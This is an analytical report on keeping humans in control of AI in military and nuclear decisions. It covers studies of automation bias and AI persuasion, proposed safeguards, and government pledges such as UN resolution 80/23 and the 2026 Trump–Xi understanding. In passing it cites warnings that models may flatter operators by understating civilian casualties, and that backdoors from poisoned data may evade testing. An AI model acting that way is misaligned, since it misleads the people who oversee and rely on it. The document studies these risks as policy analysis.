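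In practice, she has little freedom to refuse. The screen shows no alternative to sinking the boat, so she would have to devise one herself. If she holds fire and the boat attacks, investigators will find that she ignored a 94 per cent warning, but if she sinks a harmless boat, she can say that she followed the system. Amoroso and colleagues expect this uneven blame to discourage people from overriding software.

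The commander's deadline comes from the speed of the boat. Amoroso and colleagues call such time pressure inherent and distinguish it from pressure that an organisation induces by expecting people to keep up with its software. Their example of induced pressure is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source spoke of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If the sources were right, commanders could have eased the pressure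 by adding reviewers or accepting fewer targets, whereas they could not order an incoming missile to slow down.

### How often people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should cast doubt on it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents, partly because their software misidentified friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn recount in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that an established practice of relying on the automatic settings also contributed.

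In a 2024 study, 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge teaches them its limits. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

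In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked separately at wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful respondent could see the right answer. After adjusting for other differences, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

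This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training helps explain it, though they cannot prove this. The civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Identifying aircraft for a little course credit is also very different from judging an adversary's intentions as president. Everyone in both studies had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A commander who sees the recommendation first has no earlier answer of her own to defend, so she may defer more than they did.

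Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description hardly affected civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of sound judgement, and it would be if the description were accurate. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a supplier who exaggerated how much its software had been tested might mislead trained officers most.

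Reliable software can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine.

### Rejecting sound advice

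People also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they appear to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who were already right. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519).

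Kahn and colleagues also describe the USS *Vincennes*'s downing of the Iranian airliner as algorithm aversion. The label fits loosely, because the crew misread the Aegis system's data, which is different from distrusting it.

Approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a sound one both matter in judging whether a human check reduces the danger. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that software recommends an attack 1,000 times, and the reviewing officer catches half of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones.

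| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Mistaken attacks prevented | Sound attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 45 |
| 2% | 10 | 49 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 50 |

If both errors were equally bad, the officer would barely help in the first row and would make results worse in the others. This is the best argument for leaving decisions to accurate software, and it may well apply to some tactical tasks.

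It is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because one error does far more harm than the other. If a leader thinks that launching at a false alarm would be 100 times worse than answering a real attack late, then for her the one mistaken attack prevented in the last row outweighs all 50 refusals by two to one. A human check can therefore reduce the danger even when the software is more accurate than the human, but only if the human catches some errors. An officer who approves every proposal doesn't prevent any mistaken attacks, and may make leaders more willing to rely on the software because they think someone is checking it.

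The calculation also supports giving a person only a veto, the power to stop an attack that software has recommended. A leader who orders an attack when the software recommends waiting increases the risk of a mistaken war. By the same reasoning, software that warns against a human's order could be valuable, as it might have been aboard the *Vincennes*.

### An adviser that out-argues experts

The aircraft experiments gave people only a recommendation. A language model can also argue for one, and the best evidence on how well it argues comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and were paid to research them. The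 debaters moved opinions about 8 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved opinions almost 5 points more than the debaters did.

When people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, the AI also raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims generally moved opinions further, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners were making false claims.

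Much of this may not carry over to advice for leaders. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and the participants were members of the public talking to a stranger, with little at stake and no staff to contradict the AI. Its advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. In a 90-second emergency, a commander would see only a line or two, and at that length the experiment gives no reason to think software would persuade her better than a capable officer could.

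The result is more relevant to slower decisions, such as whether to join a war. A minister might question a model for 15 minutes, about as long as the conversations in the experiment. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every 23 seconds, faster than anyone could verify them. An adviser who wanted the war could also tell the model to make the strongest case for it and present its answer as neutral analysis.

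When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 13 points to 2. That is reassuring about elections that are months away, but much less so about a minister who talks to an AI and votes for war the same afternoon.

### Influence before the final choice

Software can influence a decision by shaping what a person is asked to approve. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools helped build strike packages in the Iran war, so an officer who approved one was responding to choices the software had already influenced.

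One of those choices is which data to show. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people tend to build a story from the information in front of them as if there were no other. If the commander's screen shows only the patrol boat's speed and heading, she is unlikely to wonder whether the boat makes the same run every Tuesday.

The choice of which options to list can also influence the decision. Suppose the software proposes sinking the boat, disabling its engine or jamming its radar. Jamming would look like the cautious choice, although it is a hostile act and the list omits moving the destroyer away. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) warned that automated systems could narrow leaders' options in this way when they are trying to manage escalation.

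The way a system expresses confidence can influence people just as much. People who start from a number tend to adjust it too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A sceptical commander might lower the 94 per cent to 80, although the right figure for her patrol is 14. Users may also resist anything more informative. Müller and colleagues describe a planning tool that the American military tried in 2003. Its users kept asking for one simple way to enter information instead of the richer methods it offered.

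Some distortions come from the system itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that models may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian casualties when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Adversaries may introduce other distortions. Shanahan expects them to use language models to produce tailored disinformation, which might manipulate warning indicators or even a military's internal messages. A leader could then exercise careful, independent judgement but base it on information that the enemy had helped to shape.

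### Which safeguard fixes which failure

The obvious protection against false data is a second, independent source. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose measuring how much protection a whole chain of checks provides, using a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate the chance that each safeguard fails, and multiply the estimates. Saltini and Pan suggest one in 10 million per year as a possible limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear launch.

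Suppose that software invents a missile threat once a year. An automatic check misses the error one time in 1,000, operators who consult the original sensor data miss it one time in 100, and the leader acts on the false threat one time in 100. The yearly risk is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Now suppose that the operators can see that the automatic check has passed the data. They relax, and miss the error half the time. The leader hears that both software and staff have confirmed the threat, and acts on it half the time. The risk becomes

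1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 4,000

The chain contains the same people and equipment, but automation bias has made the risk 2,500 times higher. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their method is weak at estimating human and organisational failures, which matter most here. They reply that governments that cannot quantify the risk, or cannot get it low enough, will at least have learned that a promise of human control is not sufficient.

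Based on this calculation, an inexpensive remedy would be to have operators record their own reading of the sensors before they see the software's conclusion. This would restore some of the independence between the checks, but only if the operators have the raw data and regularly practice reading it without the software.

When a staff agrees too readily, a commander can require dissent by appointing someone to argue that the recommendation is wrong. Disagreeing carries less risk for that person because it is part of the job. The practice can become a formality. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after the surprise attack of 1973, yet the Hamas attack of October 2023 surprised it again. A second AI system could argue the opposite case, but a leader might then side with whichever system made more claims.

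Displaying uncertainty addresses misunderstanding, but more explanation is not always better. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users verify an output seem to work better. The commander needs to see that the 94 per cent figure assumes that half of all boats are attackers, and what the figure would be if one in 100 were. She does not need to know how the software works.

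Training serves a similar purpose. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, say it should come with a clear statement of what each system is for. Amoroso and colleagues think training should teach scepticism as well as how to operate the system. The West Point results suggest that such training could reduce automation bias. They also suggest that it does not reduce aversion, since cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, though that measure is doubtful.

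Time for deliberation helps when the pressure to decide quickly comes from the organisation. A headquarters can set a minimum review period, or design software to slow down when a decision is hard to reverse. A panellist at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) argued that delay can calm a crisis, because human diplomatic channels make governments move more slowly and with more restraint. But an officer who has no other data to check and no one to consult during a waiting period will approve the same recommendation at the end of it.

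Governments could also limit what software may recommend. A rule might forbid software from proposing nuclear use or an attack on another nuclear power, and confine it to facts and forecasts. This would protect leaders from a persuasive case for escalation and from anchoring on the option a machine recommends. It would not have helped the president who believed that fuel trucks were missile launchers, because that error was in the facts. Limits can also erode. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which software approved for maintenance or monitoring gradually comes to be used for more sensitive work.

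Most of the failures in this section arise from the interaction between the software and its users, so tests of the software alone miss them. The Federation of American Scientists therefore includes the performance of human-AI teams in its proposals for testing. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in tests of the systems they will rely on. Testers could usefully plant errors in the software's output and count how many the leaders catch. This would provide a measured catch rate to replace the invented one in the earlier calculation.

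Müller and colleagues point out that very few people use systems at this level, and that these users change with each government, so test results for one president may be of little use for the next. Testing may also miss a backdoor left in a model by poisoned data.

None of these measures helps someone who is afraid to reject a machine's proposal. Müller and colleagues observe that the specialists who fit AI into a government's procedures are the most likely to know its faults, but often rank far below its users and may keep quiet. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That person would have a reason to check the AI's proposal, but also a reason to approve it if superiors investigate only refusals. Commanders should examine approvals as closely as refusals, including approvals that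 turned out well.

Records make such reviews possible. Probasco and colleagues propose that military units appoint responsible AI officers, who would document software faults and users' mistakes much as safety officers document accidents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve a readable trace of each system's reasoning. After an exercise, reviewers could use these records to find, for example, that a staff accepted eight of ten planted errors, though records cannot undo a nuclear launch. Records would also help meet Shanahan's demand that leaders know what role AI played in the intelligence they receive. Meeting that demand is a large task, since by his count the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications.

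### What the safeguards cost in time

The main objection to human checking is that it takes time, and an enemy may not wait. This objection is weaker in nuclear warning, because the purpose of using AI there is to give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues point out that somebody still has to verify each warning, however accurate the system is. If software saves four minutes of analysis but its output takes six minutes to verify, the leader has two minutes less to decide.

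They should count against AI only the checking time it adds, since officers needed about six minutes to reject the alarm of November 1979 without AI. A program that displayed the radar and satellite data behind its warning might add very little time, but one that gave only the warning might add more than it saved.

Delay is most dangerous for the states with the best case for automatic retaliation, which could lose their forces or their leaders in a first strike. It does far less harm when a government is deciding whether to start a war, a decision usually debated for days or weeks. A president who has a month to decide whether to attack loses little by spending an extra day testing the assumptions behind a target list.

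Even in a fast campaign, human review often requires extra staff more than extra time. A ten-minute review of each of the 13,000 targets in the Iran war would have taken about 2,170 hours, or 57 hours a day for 38 days. Seven or eight officers working ordinary shifts could have done it, and planners could have reviewed fixed targets long before the aircraft took off. A ten-minute delay would have mattered for targets that were about to move.

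The commander of the destroyer has only 90 seconds, which is too short for any review procedure, but her navy could change what she has to decide. Many warships already carry defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a mistaken shot at a missile is far less likely to start a war than a mistaken attack on a crewed vessel. If she trusts those defences, she can radio the boat, turn away and wait to see whether it fires. Her crew would bear the risk that a missile gets through, and her government ought to decide before she sails whether they should bear it to avoid a possible war.

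## What governments have promised and what the promises cover

Most government promises about AI and strategic decisions would not help the commander of that destroyer, because they concern nuclear weapons and her missiles are conventional. The main exception is an understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, but nobody has published its text. The nuclear promises also differ by a few words that determine whether they cover only the decision to launch or also the warnings and advice that inform it.

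### The pledges side by side

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the US Congress, recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since made such statements. The table draws on wording collected by the Arms Control Association. The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members hold a review conference every few years.

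| Date | State | What people are to control or do | Form and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Defence AI strategy; political |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Paper for the NPT conference; political |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by Biden and Xi; political |
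| December 2024 | United States | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025; domestic law |
| 2025 | Pakistan | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN supporting the principle; political |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking "the ultimate responsibility" | White paper; political |
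| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech in Geneva; political |
| 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Report to the NPT conference; political |
| 2026 | Russia | A "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human involvement and judgement | Report to the NPT conference; political |
| 2026 | France | The same as in August 2022 | Report to the NPT conference; political |

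Israel and North Korea are missing. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea has its 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes.

None of these pledges is a treaty. Section 1638 is the only one that a legislature has passed, and it binds nobody outside the United States. It states as American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle, which is weaker than a prohibition. The 2026 reports did not lead to a joint commitment because the NPT conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

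A political promise lasts only as long as governments choose to repeat it. The American promise has survived a change of president, since Biden's officials wrote the 2022 paper and Trump's wrote the 2026 report. It may also have encouraged other governments. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same pledge, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. Six months later Xi agreed to a narrower version.

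### From the warning to the launch

Suppose software classifies radar signals as a missile attack, summarises the attack for the President, and recommends one of three responses. The President approves it, and software sends the order to the crews. Whether the United States has done what it promised depends on which of its promises one applies.

| Step | The decision to use (Biden and Xi) | Executing the decision (section 1638) | Informing and executing (2022 paper) |
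|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the signals | no human needed | no human needed | human needed if the step is critical |
| Listing and recommending responses | no human needed | no human needed | human needed if the step is critical |
| Authorising the launch | human needed | assumes that the President decides | assumes that a person decides |
| Sending and carrying out the order | no human needed | human needed | human needed if the step is critical |

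The Biden-Xi wording is satisfied once the President approves the use of nuclear weapons. Under section 1638, a person would also have to take a deliberate step in carrying out the order. Only the 2022 wording applies to the warning and the list of responses the President receives. Software could mislead the President through either of these, even if she is free to decide.

The 2022 wording also has gaps. Nobody has said which actions count as critical. A program that removes false missile tracks from a screen might seem like routine data cleaning, but if it removed a real one, the President would not know there was anything to decide. The words "human control and involvement" set no minimum for how much time or understanding the person in control must have, so a government could claim to have complied when the control was only nominal.

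The American promise has changed slightly. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The 2026 report omits the phrase about critical actions and promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The new wording could mean that a person must take part in every step, or only that one person must take part somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation, which the drafters probably intended.

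The word "informing" already covers a good deal of software. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI is compatible with the promise if people check the results. Kimball is also concerned about the plans behind a decision. Planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis. If software had largely drawn up those options, a president who chose among them would still have made the decision to use nuclear weapons herself.

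The Chinese white paper covers more weapons than the Biden-Xi statement, but its stated aim is "to prevent unauthorized actions". This protects against accidental escalation, but not against a leader who authorises an attack because of a false report. China's defence ministry came closer to addressing that problem in March 2026, when its spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But he was criticising the United States, and did not say how much influence China would allow its own AI systems.

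India's wording has become narrower. In February its foreign secretary said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which could include decisions to move them or raise their alert level. On 19 October an Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The change may mean nothing, since speakers do not always choose such words carefully. Pakistan supported the principle and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, that term covers only the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan.

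None of the nuclear pledges limits AI in conventional forces that threaten nuclear ones. A state could keep every promise in the table and still use AI to find another state's missile submarines. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists such conventional weapons as a separate danger to nuclear stability.

### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

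In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. It made the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

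The complaint has some merit. Su and colleagues also find that states share no definition of human control. Some may take it to mean a human in the loop, and others a human on the loop. A state that signed a treaty containing the term could honestly believe it was complying while its rivals accused it of cheating.

But this is a reason to define the term, and Russia's own promise is at least as vague. A "decisive role" for human judgement, with "strict oversight" by the country's leaders, could mean that a president makes every nuclear decision, or that leaders switch on Perimeter in a crisis and leave the rest to the system. A year after objecting that common understandings were missing, Russia voted against a UN resolution that called on states to develop them.

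### UN resolution 80/23

The General Assembly adopted that resolution on 1 December 2025. Mexico had proposed it, and it was the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the operative part has four paragraphs:

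1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and putting it into practice, and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invites these states to report on their measures voluntarily, without prejudice to national security.
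3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session.

The resolution uses the strong word "demands", but resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The demand covers the whole nuclear command system, not just the decision to launch, although overseeing a system requires less of a person than approving each of its actions.

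The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The committee vote some weeks earlier was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

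Britain and France opposed the resolution, although both had promised in 2022 to keep human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and the resolution's preamble notes that promise. They explained their votes on the session's nuclear resolutions in a joint statement with the United States, which the French delegation delivered. They began the statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), by describing the NPT as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. A few days later, the American delegate referred to this statement, told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

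The United States made its best-known argument when explaining its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which it said risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The same worry may have influenced its vote on the resolution on nuclear command, but the American delegation was not discussing that resolution at the time.

The Russian outlet Pravda.ru, drawing on the South China Morning Post, says that nuclear-armed states objected to vague language that might restrict their military development. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but the objection is plausible. Warning systems exist to prompt decisions, so a strict reader might say that any automatic alarm "initiates" a decision on nuclear use, although nobody wants to ban alarms.

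States without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not take account of what is specific to human control in the nuclear field or spell out how the follow-up work should proceed. It also thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, by contrast, complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it.

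There appears to be no public record of a vote on a successor resolution in 2026, although the subject was due to come up again and the committee was voting on other nuclear texts in late October. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the 2025 resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In practice, the resolution has so far mainly given states a regular occasion to discuss the subject.

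### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC what they had agreed about AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of the interview. Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

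- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different promises. Bessent's first version would seem to rule out the automatic missile defences on many warships, while the other two would allow them because firing at a missile is not a major action. The last version might require so little that, in the Iran war, a single human order to begin the campaign could have satisfied it for all 13,000 strikes that followed. "Involved" is weaker than "in the loop", since a person can be involved without being able to stop anything.

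All three versions cover more than nuclear weapons, which is the understanding's main advance on the Biden-Xi statement. Sinking the patrol boat in the destroyer example could count as a major action if governments defined the term by foreseeable consequences, but probably not if they defined it by weapon or by the officer's rank. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

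The evidence that China agreed to any of these versions is thin. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That phrase concerns AI in general and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safety measures together, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*. This is also less specific than Bessent's account. No Chinese official appears to have since confirmed the language about major military actions.

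In 2024, by contrast, both governments put their shorter promise in writing. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported at the time that the Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the White House's point. The 2026 understanding is therefore broader but much less certain.

Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three adopted a separate "Declaration towards Peace". It reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. It also deals with oil products, UN reform and the International Criminal Court. Its reported contents do not mention AI, although Pravda.ru, again relaying the South China Morning Post, had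 said that the three countries were discussing human control of nuclear decisions at the summit. They could still take up the subject in the promised dialogue.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The meeting would be an obvious opportunity to put the understanding in writing, but reports previewing it have focused on tariffs.

### Why software is hard to verify

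Arms control has worked best with durable objects that inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, let each side visit the other's bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. It expired in early 2026.

A state can hide forbidden software from inspectors by deleting it temporarily. Suppose a state has 20 command posts and runs a forbidden program at four of them, and inspectors visit five chosen at random. If the program stays in place, the inspectors have about a 72 per cent chance of visiting at least one post that runs it. If technicians can delete it when the inspectors reach the gate and restore it after they leave, the inspectors have no chance of finding it, even if they visit all 20 posts.

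A government might also be able to break the promise by changing a single setting. An inspector who found Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand in manual mode could not know whether it would still be in that mode an hour later. The owner would also be reluctant to show her the program. If the system used a large AI model, she could not tell how it would behave in a crisis even with full access.

How people use the software is the hardest thing to verify. Two countries could buy the same program, and officers in one might question its warnings while officers in the other approved them within seconds. An inspector would have to find out how much time the officers had, how they had trained and what happened to those who refused, none of which shows up in satellite photographs.

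### What governments could still agree on

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions on how to put human control into practice. Definitions are probably the best place to begin, because nobody can check a promise whose meaning is unclear. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese use of "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to software for technical command systems, whereas the American use includes the infrastructure for warning, planning, decision-making and directing forces. If the two governments promised human control of NC3, the Americans might think the promise covered the analysis of satellite data, while the Chinese might not.

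Su and colleagues want states to say which nuclear functions need human oversight, and to support this with safety standards and testing. But precise terms are harder to agree on. Both sides presumably accepted the Biden-Xi sentence partly because it required so little of them.

Officials might find invented cases easier to discuss than definitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Officials from two countries could discuss whether each of ten such scenarios would break their promise. They might start with a president who has ten seconds to approve a launch, or a staff whose software offers only one option. They wouldn't have to reveal anything about their real systems, and any disagreement would show where the wording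 needed revision.

Exchanges of doctrine would go further, since each state would describe its own rules for using AI in warning and command. Resolution 80/23 calls for something similar in public. A government could lie, but an account that differed from its officers' practice would be awkward to maintain over many years and meetings. Secrecy is the more serious obstacle, because a state that explained how long its leaders take to confirm a warning would also tell an attacker how much time it had.

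Private talks might help with this. Pravda.ru, citing the Arms Control Association, says that the five recognised nuclear powers hold closed consultations that cover reducing AI risks. Other countries, which would also suffer in a nuclear war, cannot see what they discuss. Su and colleagues suggest also using wider forums, such as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the 2024 summit, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a document that repeated the "informing and executing" wording, but the Arms Control Association does not list China, Russia or India among its supporters.

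Channels for reporting incidents have the best precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. States could extend such an agreement to AI failures. If an automated system jammed another country's drone by mistake, the country that owned the system could say so within minutes and promise to switch it off.

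A government could misuse such a channel by claiming that a deliberate attack was an accident. The message would be more convincing if the other side could see supporting evidence, such as the jamming stopping at once. However, both sides can test the channel every day, and it does not require them to verify software.

Inspecting procedures would avoid some of the problems of inspecting code. For example, a state could invite observers to an exercise and show that two officers have to act before an order goes out, although it could stage the exercise to hide its usual procedures. Pravda.ru mentions proposals to separate launch systems from networks that run AI, using devices that let data travel in only one direction. An inspector could physically examine such a device but could not rule out a second route elsewhere in the network. No nuclear power seems likely to admit a rival to its command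 posts soon, but allies could try the method on each other first.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for cooperative agreements to turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards. Of the measures discussed here, scenarios and incident channels are most likely to come first because they require the least trust, but neither would prove that a state was keeping its promise.

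### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth having

Critics can reasonably question whether such promises achieve anything, since a government could still automate its nuclear forces in secret, and one with no wish to automate them would have kept people in control anyway. A pledge may even do harm if it persuades others that they no longer need to worry.

The history of biological weapons supports this view. The 1972 convention banning them had no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a vast weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

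A more encouraging case dates from the autumn of 1991, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons from service. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, but both countries removed thousands of weapons. Both governments wanted to do so because the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither wanted such weapons to go missing. Unverified promises can apparently help governments take joint steps that each would hesitate to take alone.

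Armed forces consist of many offices, and most people in them follow written policy without knowing what the president privately wants. The critics also overlook this when they treat a government as one person with one intention. If the policy requires a person to confirm each warning, engineers have to build a screen for this, and instructors have to teach officers to use it. After some years, a leader who wanted to remove that person would have to change equipment, manuals and habits, and more people would notice.

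Promises can also affect rivals' expectations. If an American president believes that a person in Beijing will decide how to respond to a strange signal, she has a reason to telephone. A state that has promised human control would also find it awkward to threaten automatic retaliation, because it would have to admit that it had broken its promise or was bluffing. Promises probably have the least effect on a government that fears losing its leaders or its weapons in a first strike.

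A pledge's wording affects how useful it is inside a government. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested missile-warning software. If the armed forces wanted to connect that software to a fully automated process in nuclear command, an official who objected could cite the American promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the President's decisions. The official could not cite the Biden-Xi wording, because a president who acted on the automated warning would still have made the decision to use nuclear weapons.
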